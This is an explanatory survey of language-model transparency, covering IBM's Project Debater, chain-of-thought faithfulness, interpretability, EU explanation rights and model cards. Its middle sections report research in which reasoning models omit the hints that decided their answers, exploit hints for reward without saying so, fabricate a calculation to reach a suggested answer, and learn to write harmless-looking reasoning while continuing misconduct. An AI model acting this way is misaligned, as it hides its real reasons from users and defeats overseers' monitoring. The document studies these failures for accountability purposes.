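# Transparency and Governance of Black-Box Language Models

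## Project Debater and the problem of opaque language systems

A language model is a computer program, trained on text, that predicts and produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them for arguments, summaries and advice on subjects from tax to medicine. Users can see what goes in and what comes out, but not how the model gets from one to the other, so engineers call it a black box. Opacity is the general term for not being open to inspection. The usual remedy is disclosure, in which a company gives information to users, regulators, auditors or the public. The duty to disclose may fall on the developer, which trains the model (EU law calls it the provider), or on the deployer, which uses the model with customers, citizens or staff. A bank that runs its help desk on another firm's model is a deployer.

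People worried about persuasive machines whose reasoning nobody could follow before today's chatbots existed. Much of that worry was about Project Debater, a system that IBM began building in 2012 to hold a live spoken debate with a human expert. IBM described the design in unusual detail, so readers can tell which parts of the system were opaque and which only looked opaque.

### The debate of February 2019

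On 11 February 2019, IBM's Project Debater debated Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world universities championship, in San Francisco. The motion was that we should subsidise preschools, and the system argued in favour. Both sides learned the motion fifteen minutes beforehand. Each then gave a four-minute opening speech, a four-minute second speech and a two-minute closing statement.

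The audience saw very little of how the system worked. *IBM’s AI ‘Miss Debater’ Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* (Carville and Kahn, 2019) describes a black box of human height, with three blue circles that turned while the software searched its files. A synthetic female voice greeted Natarajan, "I suspect you have never debated a machine". IBM had scripted that greeting and told the audience so. The system also named some of its sources aloud in its speeches, including the National Institute for Early Education Research and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (VentureBeat, 2019).

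Natarajan won the audience vote, which was decided by how many people each side won over. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) point out in *An autonomous debating system*, their account of the project in *Nature*, that 79% of the audience already favoured the subsidy and 13% opposed it, so the machine had far fewer people left to convince. VentureBeat called the result a draw because 17% of each camp had changed their minds, but even on those figures it was not a draw, since 17% of the larger camp is about 13 points of the audience and 17% of the smaller one is about 2.

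The machine did better on another question. More than half of the audience told pollsters that it had enriched their knowledge, against about a fifth for Natarajan. Noam Slonim, who led the project, said this happened in almost all of the system's debates with humans, in an interview that the journalist Pakinam Amer published as *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*. He also suggested that a machine quoting numbers has its own credibility with listeners. If so, the audience found the machine credible without being able to check its evidence, since people in the hall could hear the name of an institute but had no means of looking up what it had found.

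IBM had also chosen the motion with some care. According to Slonim's slides, *Project Debater*, the developers had never trained the system on preschool subsidies, but they took the topic from their test set after judging its chances of producing a meaningful debate. The debate was a fair contest on an unseen topic, though not a random sample of what the system could do.

### From newspaper article to speech

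Slonim and his colleagues thought it implausible that a single neural network could conduct a debate. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Engineers train it by showing it examples and gradually adjusting the weights until its outputs come close to the desired ones. IBM instead used many small networks, each for a narrow task, and combined them with search queries, word lists, hand-written text and fixed rules.

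Most of the material came from argument mining, the automatic search for claims and evidence in a large body of text. IBM's software had split some 400 million newspaper and journal articles, supplied by the database company LexisNexis, into about ten billion sentences in advance. It had then indexed each sentence by its words, the people and organisations it mentioned, and the Wikipedia concepts it referred to. Once the system received a motion, it queried this index.

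*Corpus Wide Argument Mining* (Ein-Dor, Shnarch and colleagues, 2019) gives an example on gambling. One query matches sentences that contain four things in a fixed order, with other words allowed in between: a term from a list of words about studies, the word "that", the topic, and a term from a list of words that express sentiment. It finds, among others, a sentence about research by Healthy Stadia and the University of Glasgow, which "warns that gambling is a public health issue with potential for harm". IBM could disclose everything behind this result: the article, its date, the query and the lists. It did publish the queries and the lists, and anyone who has them can see why the query found the sentence.

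The queries return up to 12,000 sentences for each type of evidence, but the IBM team estimated from a sample that only about three in ten are evidence for or against the motion. A neural network therefore takes each sentence together with the motion and scores how likely the sentence is to be evidence, and the system ranks the sentences by score. Crowd workers labelled 198,457 sentences by majority vote. IBM trained the network on about 154,000 of them and kept the rest to check it during development. In a test on 100 new motions, 95% of the forty top-ranked sentences per motion were evidence.

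IBM could disclose the Glasgow sentence's score and rank, the labelled examples and the error rate, but it could not explain why the network scored this sentence above its neighbour. Ein-Dor and colleagues print pairs of similar sentences that their model told apart correctly. On the motion that blood donation should be mandatory, it accepted a study in which donors had an 88% lower risk of heart attack and stroke, and rejected a statistic that students give about 80% of the blood collected in one country. A reader can see why only the study bears on the motion. The score doesn't show whether the network used a similar reason, because it comes from a very long sum over the weights, and no single weight stands for "this finding is relevant".

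Next the system had to determine which side a sentence supported. *Advances in Debating Technologies*, a tutorial by Slonim and colleagues (2021), describes the method used in the live debate. A rule looked for expressions of contrast around the topic, such as "alternatives to". Two programs then judged the sentiment towards the topic, one using word lists and the other a neural network, and for evidence the system required both to agree. In the Glasgow sentence, the word "harm" counts against gambling and so in favour of a ban. A person can retrace the word-list method by hand, whereas the neural network gives only a verdict and a number.

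Fixed rules then turned the surviving sentences into a speech. The software removed near-duplicates, grouped the remaining sentences by similarity of meaning, and looked for a Wikipedia concept, such as "poverty", that was unusually frequent in a group. It used that concept to introduce the group's paragraph. After some light rephrasing, a template put the speech in order: greeting, framing of the debate, general arguments, an outline of the main points, then the specific evidence. IBM could print the template and the rules in full, although some of the similarity and quality measures they used also came from neural networks.

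### The hand-written part

Much of each speech came from material that IBM's staff had written or edited, rather than from newspapers. This store of general arguments, quotations, analogies and opening lines, which the *Nature* paper calls the argument knowledge base, was sorted into themes. One theme contained the argument that a ban creates a black market, which can be used in debates on both alcohol and organ sales. A classifier picked the themes that fitted the motion. It had to recognise when an argument did not suit a particular ban. For example, Slonim told Amer that nobody expects a black market in internet cookies.

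Across 78 motions, mined arguments made up 41.8% of the words in Project Debater's output, the knowledge base 27.0%, and stock phrases 17.6%. The rest was rebuttal. People had written or edited the knowledge base text and stock phrases, close to 45% of the words, before the system received the motion. This matters to anyone who heard the speeches as the system's own reasoning, and IBM could have marked every such passage in the transcript with its origin.

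Before the opponent spoke, the system listed claims that the other side might make, drawing on the mined articles, the knowledge base and, for a few motions, a public debating website. Speech recognition then transcribed the opponent's speech, other components checked which of the listed claims occurred in it, and the system answered those with prepared or mined replies. *Towards Effective Rebuttal* (2019), a paper on the listening step, concedes that it is far from trivial to assume the opponent will make the listed claims, because a given debater may not use claims that are common in newspapers. IBM could show the list, the transcript, the supposed match and the source of the reply. But where a trained component decided that the speech contained a claim, the reasons for its decision are as hard to state as the reasons for the ranker's.

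This design's failures are the best evidence that its output can be traced to its source. Slonim's slides give several examples. A stock argument held that people enjoy gambling, so we should mend it and not abolish it; when the topic was assisted suicide, the system recommended mending that too. A component that looks for alternatives to the topic proposed global cooling as a welcome alternative to global warming. The system also treated a sarcastic article as sincere. In each case an engineer can identify the part at fault, whether a template, the step that widens the topic or the corpus. The *Nature* paper applies the same analysis systematically to 36 further motions. Wrong-stance and off-topic passages appeared in nearly all of them, and the worst speeches had errors throughout, as when a debate on artificial insemination filled up with arguments about livestock.

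### The evaluation on 78 motions

A single debate before one audience is weak evidence, so IBM ran two larger tests on 78 motions. In the first, fifteen crowd workers read each opening speech without knowing its source and rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether it was a good opening speech for the topic. Project Debater scored higher than every other automatic method and higher than speeches assembled from human-written arguments, but significantly lower than human experts. In the second test, twenty workers read an opening speech by the system, a reply by a human expert and a further speech by the system, then rated whether the first speaker performed decently. The average rating was above the neutral 3 for all but three motions, and at least 4 for 50 of the 78.

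The developers acknowledge weak points in the evaluation. The workers read the speeches instead of hearing them. The human reply in the second test answered a different human's speech, so it was not a real exchange, and the comparison was with simple controls, such as a speech on the wrong motion, instead of an experienced debater in a full debate. The developers repeated the exercise on 36 fresh motions to check whether they had tuned the system to their own test topics, and found little sign of it. A more important gap for governance is that both headline ratings measure how good a speech seems to a reader, and a speech can seem good while misreporting a study. The developers could have checked the quoted evidence against the articles, because the system had a record of where each sentence came from.

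### Models that leave no such trail

In 2021, Project Debater outperformed other methods, including GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and IBM trained further on about two thousand human debate speeches. GPT-2's successors now dominate the field, and they work in a completely different way from Project Debater.

A language model of this type first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. The lists pass through many layers of arithmetic with the model's weights, of which there are billions. Out of the last layer comes a probability for every token that could follow. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If x is the user's question and w₁, w₂, … are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

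p(w₁ | x) × p(w₂ | x, w₁) × p(w₃ | x, w₁, w₂) × …

In training, the developer runs the model on a vast amount of text and, after each batch, adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Later rounds of training favour answers that human raters or other programs score highly. Such a model is called end-to-end because a single set of weights, adjusted together, handles every step from question to answer.

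When asked for a speech against gambling, a model of this kind may well produce a sentence about research at Glasgow without retrieving it from an article or ranking it above 12,000 others. The developer can log the probability of each token and all the intermediate values, but the log will look much the same whether the study exists, exists with a different finding, or is invented. Chatbots that search the web before answering can show which pages they retrieved, but what the model took from a page and why it used one rather than another remain hidden in the weights. For a few models with public training data, tools can find training text that resembles an answer, but they can't show that the text caused it.

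For *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), Sternlicht, Gera, Slonim and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches on the topics used in the 2021 study, each about 600 words long and from a single prompt. Five language models acting as judges all rated these speeches above the human experts' speeches from that study. No people rated the new speeches, so some doubt remains. On the older material, the strongest judges ranked the sources much as human raters had, but were harsher on machine-generated text, which makes their preference for GPT-4.1 more striking. Judges from other developers shared that preference. The 2021 paper was written on the presumption that debating was not a task for a single end-to-end model, but within five years that no longer held, at least for opening speeches.

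Project Debater was therefore less opaque than its reputation suggested, and less opaque than the systems that replaced it. The San Francisco audience could not have known this, because almost none of the trail was available to them.

### What *Nature* asked for and what IBM opened

In April 2021, a few weeks after the paper appeared, *Nature* published an editorial on it titled "Am I arguing with a machine?". The editorial argued that people should know when they are dealing with a machine and that somebody traceable should be responsible for it. It also called for the data and algorithms to be open, and for developers to put their systems through trials, as drug companies must with a new medicine.

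The 2019 debate easily meets the demands for notice and responsibility, given the greeting and the venue, which was IBM's own conference. These are also the easiest demands to meet, and meeting them doesn't show a listener whether an argument is sound. The comparison with drugs sets a stricter standard. A drug trial looks for harm as well as benefit, follows a plan fixed in advance, and goes to a regulator who can refuse approval. IBM designed and ran its own evaluation, reported how good the speeches were, and faced outside review only from the journal's reviewers. That is normal for a research demonstration, but it would be weak support for a product that argues with voters.

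IBM's strongest claims of openness concerned data and algorithms. *Project Debater APIs* (Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues, 2021) presents twelve of the system's components as online services, free for academic use and under licence for commercial use. With a key from IBM, a researcher could submit a sentence and a topic and receive a score for evidence, quality or stance. Specialists call this black-box access because outsiders can test how a component behaves but cannot examine or change its weights. White-box access would include the weights and the internal computations.

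IBM's openness was limited for both the search corpus and the labelled data. The searchable index that came with the services covered Wikipedia, but the debate speeches drew on LexisNexis articles, which IBM had under licence and could not freely share. Ein-Dor and colleagues gave a download address for their 29,429 labelled sentences from Wikipedia but none for the 198,457 from the news corpus, although the news sentences produced the better models. An outsider could therefore try the ranker on their own sentences but could not repeat the search behind the preschool speech or find out which evidence the system had left out.

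The other, less obvious limit is that researchers who tested the service were studying a successor to the stance component used in the live debate. By 2021 IBM had replaced that component with a newer network, trained on roughly ten times as much data, and the service offered the newer kind.

A modest disclosure would have helped the audience judge bias in the sources. Slonim told Amer that if a search finds a thousand arguments for a motion and five against, the imbalance is plain to see, whether or not it is justified. The system had such counts for every motion. Showing both numbers on screen would have given the audience some idea of the pool the speeches drew on, without requiring IBM to release any licensed articles.

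### Secrecy, expertise and the nature of the system

IBM's licence and its neural ranker both prevent outsiders from getting an answer, but for unrelated reasons. *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article by the sociologist Jenna Burrell about spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, makes the standard distinction between three forms of opacity. An algorithm may be opaque because a company or state keeps it secret, because most people lack the specialist skill of reading code, or because of the way machine learning programs work and the scale at which they operate.

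In principle, disclosure solves the problem of secrecy. The LexisNexis articles exist and can be read, but a contract restricts access to them. A law or a better contract could open them to an auditor, if not to everyone. A company with good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting personal data or guarding against attacks, can limit disclosure to people bound by confidentiality.

The opacity that comes from a lack of expertise can only partly be overcome. IBM's queries and word lists have been public for years, but they are of no use to people who lack the expertise to use them. An intermediary, such as a journalist, a consumer body or an auditor, can help by reading the technical material and reporting on it in ordinary language. The public then depends on the intermediary's competence and honesty, which may still be worthwhile, as it is with accountants.

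Disclosure alone does little against the third form of opacity. Several developers publish all of a model's weights, which lets specialists run experiments on its inner workings that nobody could run from outside. These experiments sometimes find real mechanisms. But billions of numbers don't explain why a model produced a particular output, and there may be no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Developers can still disclose what went into the model, how often it errs and on what, who tested it, and where it is in use. Most of the remedies that governments and companies have proposed rely on this kind of information. They govern a system based on its record, much as a hospital relies on a drug whose mechanism is poorly understood.

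### Three questions to ask of a disclosure

More information is not always better. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that the ideal of transparency rests on the doubtful assumptions that seeing a system leads to understanding it, and that understanding it leads to holding someone to account. A company can hide a revealing fact by disclosing it among many others. People may also learn exactly what is wrong and have no power to change it.

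Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had taken a more hopeful view in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of public disclosure rules in fields such as food, finance and pollution. They argued that a rule works when people use the information in decisions they already make, and the discloser notices the changed decisions and responds. Los Angeles County, for example, required restaurants to post hygiene grades in their windows. Diners saw the grades while choosing where to eat, which gave restaurants a reason to clean their kitchens. The grades also came from inspectors' visits, an independent check that many disclosures about AI lack.

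These works suggest asking what any disclosure about a language model states, who can use it, and who can check it. A disclosure often states less than its heading implies. For example, a score for evidence does not give a reason, and a list of sources does not show what the system left out. Whether people can use a disclosure depends as much on when they receive it and whether they have a choice to make as on how clear it is. The most valuable check is a test that an outsider with no stake in the result can repeat, and the least valuable is the discloser's own assurance.

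IBM's transcript of the preschool debate is a good test case for these questions. Published with the *Nature* paper, it contains the words spoken, notes on how the system was operating throughout, and the result of the vote. Researchers in the field can learn a great deal from it, but it came out two years after the debate, too late to help the people who voted in the hall. A reader with a LexisNexis subscription can look up an article behind a quoted finding and check whether the speech reported it fairly, but only IBM could run the search again.

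## Can a model explain its own reasoning?

A chatbot's answer comes with no record like Project Debater's, which led from a sentence back to a newspaper article. But a user can ask the chatbot why it gave the answer, and it will write a reason. Many models also write out their working before they answer, and researchers who have a model's weights can analyse the computation itself. Each of these might serve as an explanation, and the test for all of them is faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation reports what actually produced the answer. A reason can be a good argument for the answer without being faithful.

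### Reasons given on request

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But they also traced the computation, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a different method. One path through the model estimated the sum at about 92, while another calculated that the last digit was 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

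Anthropic suggests that the model's explanation of how it adds doesn't match its actual method because it learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to add as training adjusted its weights. The same problem affects any explanation a user asks for after the model has answered. The model produces that explanation as it produces all its text, by picking probable next tokens, and the most probable explanation is often the one a person would have given.

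If a model wrongly explains how it added two numbers, the mistake does no harm because anyone can check the sum. But a job applicant who asks why a model ranked her low has nothing to check its explanation against.

Outsiders can sometimes find the cause of a model's behaviour by experiment. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes software that looks for odd behaviour in a model and then edits the prompt to see what makes it go away. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with two parameters named max and min. Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the arithmetic gives 2 to 11. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs. When the software renamed the parameters a and b and left the arithmetic alone, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs, which showed that the original names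 had misled the model. The software didn't need the model's own explanation or access to its weights. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such edits, costs a dollar or two.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results. They showed the models their own earlier answers and asked, as a yes-or-no question, whether a particular edit would have changed them. Training improved the predictions considerably, even on prompts from a different source, but training the models to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. This limits what users gain, because the yes-or-no question only helps someone who already suspects the cause.

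### The chain of thought

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before it gives its answer. It is a better candidate for an explanation than a reason written afterwards, because it can affect the answer. The model calculates each new token from all the text so far, including the chain of thought. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 may write that the third side is 13, then add the three sides to get 30. If a problem is too hard for one pass through the layers, the model cannot solve it without writing something down.

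Even so, the written steps may have little to do with the result. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in which a model writes 16 for the third side of a triangle, later uses 13 without comment, and gets the right perimeter. The 13 must have come from computation that the text leaves out. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether answers depend on the written steps by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the altered step probably had little effect on it. They found that this dependence varied a great deal from task to task. But as Barez and colleagues point out, a model given reasoning it would never have written may change its answer just because the text is strange.

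Many researchers still treat the chain of thought as a true record of a model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, most of them from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and had a language model sort them by what they claimed. In 217 of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought being faithful. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

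### The hint test

Researchers most often test faithfulness by planting a cause in the prompt and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

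Suppose the researcher does this with 100 questions. The model switches to the hinted option on 40 of them, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases. Then:

faithfulness = switches whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches = 10 ÷ 40 = 25%

The researcher excludes the other 60 questions because the hint didn't change the model's answers, so there is no influence for the model to report. A careful researcher also repeats the questions without the hint, since models sometimes change their answers by chance. If 4 of the 100 answers would have switched to the hinted option anyway, the hint accounts for about 36 of the 40 switches.

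Miles Turpin and colleagues began this line of work in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter, then asked them a new question. The models tended to pick that letter, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for whatever wrong option the model had chosen.

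Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought by default. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint on questions from two standard benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. Young (2026) summarises the results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The unfaithful chains, which left out the hint, were longer than the faithful ones, so a long chain is not evidence of faithfulness. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved faithfulness a little and then stopped helping. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

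Young repeated the test on twelve models whose weights are public. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Model size made little difference, but the type of hint mattered a lot. The reasoning mentioned the hint 79.4% of the time when it was a leaked answer key, and 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that the model itself had chosen an option in an earlier conversation.

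Faithfulness scores for DeepSeek-R1 vary widely with the test used. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured 39%, and Young measured 74.8%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59%, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the reasoning training. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and his judge, another language model, accepted a broader range of mentions. The choice of judge alone can change the score. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% with one judge and 98.9% with a combination of keyword search and three other judges. A developer that publishes a faithfulness score should therefore also publish the wording of the hints and the rules for judging.

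Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because a summary of a long calculation has to leave things out and doing so doesn't make it false. Barez and colleagues accept that the test can overstate the problem. But the objection is weaker when the missing item decided the answer, as it does by design in most of the counted cases. For example, a patient would want to know if a remark in the prompt had changed a chatbot's advice.

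Another objection is that people rationalise too. Barez and colleagues reply that investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas users often rely on a chain of thought without such checks. They add that training can teach a model, even by accident, to keep its real objective out of its chain of thought.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The newest replication, from October 2026, gives a more encouraging result. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tests an idea that Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had tried only on Google's own models. A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it, but if it has to work the hint out first, for instance by solving an arithmetic problem that gives the letter of the answer, it may need to do so in writing, where a reader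 can see it.

Dhoot and colleagues tested both kinds of hint on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 60 difficult science questions per model that the model could normally answer. They measured how often each model followed the hint without mentioning it, minus how often it chose the same option with no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always mentioned them.

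The experiment cannot show whether a model ignored a complex hint because it couldn't solve it or because it was less inclined to use the hint once it had to reason. The protection also depends on the model, because a stronger model may not need to write out steps that a weaker one does. Most of the models needed written working to decode a hint that involved multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 barely did.

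Planted hints are also a narrow sample of what influences a model. How faithful the reasoning is depends on where a cue appears and how it is delivered, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026). So a faithfulness score measured with hints in the user's question may not hold for a cue in a document the model reads.

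### Summaries in place of raw reasoning

Users of the best-known chatbots often can't read the full chain of thought. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw text and showed a model-written summary. Google and Anthropic moved to summaries in 2025. Developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 leave the whole text visible.

OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding the raw chain of thought from users: user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. Raw reasoning is long and messy, and a rival can use it to train its own model. OpenAI also wanted to read the chain of thought for signs of misconduct, so it did not want to train the model to keep that text polite and presentable. Without that training, the text may contain things a company doesn't want to show its customers. Later work by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI supports the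 decision to avoid such training. When they penalised a model for suspicious reasoning, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and continued the misconduct. A rule that forced companies to publish every chain of thought could therefore make the text less informative, if companies then trained their models to write for the public.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for hiding a model's reasoning from the user's point of view, and users lose considerable information. Young searched for keywords mentioning the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. A keyword count is crude, but the gap is very large. A summary of the reasoning may omit the hint, and users can't check it against the original.

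Hidden reasoning also limits outside testers. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for the UK AI Security Institute, they had the full chain of thought for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the same institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

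### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model from its weights and internal activity rather than relying on its own account. Anthropic's method looks for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, and traces how one feature leads to another. Researchers then alter a feature to test whether it affects the answer. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered Sacramento. Unlike a statement by the model, this kind of experiment shows that the intermediate step contributed to the answer.

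The method can also expose an unfaithful chain of thought. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it can't compute on its own, and told it that the final answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that multiplied a cosine of 0.8 by 5. Internally, it had worked backwards from the 4 to find a value that would produce that answer.

Such analysis covers only a small part of what a model does. In March 2025 Anthropic said that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Researchers haven't agreed how to measure coverage as a percentage, but the evidence from late 2026 doesn't suggest that they can read a whole frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Barez and colleagues wrote in November that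 current tools often need a lot of computing power, do not scale to frontier models and can confuse even experts.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three of these tools help predict what a model will do. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript from a smaller model, along with a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated whether the edit would change the smaller model's behaviour. In some runs it could also consult a tool that described the smaller model's internal activity in words or as a list of features. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions stated the causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where it existed. The same kinds of tool had helped researchers find quirks that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so they seem to be better at finding planted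 quirks than at explaining everyday behaviour.

How much interpretability can reveal to outsiders also depends on who holds the model's weights. If the model is closed, outsiders have to rely on examples the developer chooses, unless the developer grants an auditor white-box access.

### The legal right to an explanation

European law gives some people a right to an explanation whether or not the technology can supply one. When a machine alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted such decisions broadly in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, holding that a credit score can itself qualify if a lender relies heavily on it.

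In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

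Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court rejected both a general exemption for trade secrets and an automatic right to see them. A company that claims a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The person still has to trust that decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which applies to most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education and access to essential services among the fields in that annex. The right applies even if the AI system did not make the decision alone. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers from Agent Liability EU, an affected person can obtain from the deployer a clear account of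 the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The provider has no direct duty to that person, but must give the deployer instructions with the information the deployer needs.

On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the postponed sections contain both the rule that classifies a system as high-risk and the provider's duty to supply instructions, so a deployer can argue that no system yet counts as high-risk for the purposes of Article 86. Until December 2027, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

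The Court asked for the principles actually applied. An employer that uses a language model to reject job applications can easily describe the model's role, the instructions it gave the model and the documents the model read, but neither the employer nor the developer can determine those principles by inspecting the model's weights. The employer should not simply pass on the model's own reason for a rejection, because the hint tests show that such text can omit the deciding factor.

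The Court's remark about different data suggests a way to explain a decision. The employer can change one fact in the application and run the model again many times, as Karvonen and colleagues did with the parameter names. Suppose the model rejects the original application in 27 of 30 runs, but in only 6 of 30 once the employer removes a two-year gap in employment. This comparison is concise, intelligible and true of this decision, and it needs only black-box access. However, the employer must still have the exact prompt and the same version of the model. The employer also chooses which facts to vary, so it could test the gap in employment but not the applicant's foreign name. An authority that can order further runs would be a useful check. The Court was dealing with a credit score, and it is not yet clear whether judges will accept this kind of evidence for a language model.

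### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions should be made with models people can understand directly, rather than with black boxes that need explaining. Her 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, is mainly about explanations from a second, simpler model built to imitate the black box. A simple model that always agreed with the black box would make the black box unnecessary, but one that agrees 90% of the time gives a wrong explanation in a tenth of cases, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

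Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least when the data are a table of meaningful facts. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It can use more than a hundred factors, and its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues found a short list of rules that was about as accurate on data from Florida. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can easily see if the court has the wrong number of prior offences. Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. Her milder alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods are.

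The philosopher Alex John London replied in the same year with a comparison to medicine. Doctors trust a drug because of its trials, even if nobody knows how it works, and London would also judge a diagnostic system by its tested accuracy. This is a good argument for a tool that has been through many independent trials. It helps less with an individual complaint, since a reliable system can still have used a wrong fact about one person. In 2022 another philosopher, Will Fleisher, argued that a simplified account of a black box can give understanding in the same way as scientists' idealised models, which are false in detail, such as a gas whose molecules take up no space. That works if the user knows what the simplification leaves out, but someone reading a chain of thought usually doesn't know this.

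Rudin's rule applies only where an interpretable model performs as well as a black-box one, and no interpretable model can yet read a letter of complaint or a medical history as well as a large language model can. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to build language models that are easier to understand, for instance by forcing most of the weights to zero during training. The resulting circuits are small enough to study, but such a model would have to be impractically large to perform as well as an ordinary one.

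Many high-stakes decisions don't need a language model for the final step. A lender can use one to extract income and debts from an applicant's documents and then apply a published scorecard to the figures. The extraction remains opaque, but the applicant can check each figure against her documents and correct any errors.

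## Model cards and other documentation

An explanation of a single answer helps the person who received it, but someone choosing a model needs to know how it behaves across many answers, what its developer has tested, and which uses the developer advises against. Developers publish this information with the model in a document usually called a model card or system card.

### From datasheets to system cards

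This kind of documentation began with datasets in 2018, when the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets. They wanted every dataset to come with a datasheet, as electronic components do, answering set questions about who collected the data, how, and for what purpose. In the same year, researchers at IBM proposed FactSheets, which they modelled on the declarations in which suppliers state that a product meets a standard. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card, a one- or two-page document that describes a model's intended uses and reports its test results for different groups of people. One of their example cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates for men and women and for older and younger people.

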